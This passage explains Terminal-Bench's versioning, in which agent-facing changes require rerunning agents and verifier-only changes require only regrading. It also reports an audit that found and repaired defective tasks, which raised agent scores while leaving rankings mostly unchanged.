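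Terminal-Bench's version numbers reflect this difference. A change to what the agent sees, such as a new prompt, raises the first number, and the team must rerun the agents. A change to the verifier alone raises the second number, and the team only has to regrade the saved artifacts. This is possible because, since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has kept the agent and the verifier in separate containers and stored what passes between them.

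The same review can turn up false rejects. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 with automatic checks and a model judge, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their ranking hardly changed.
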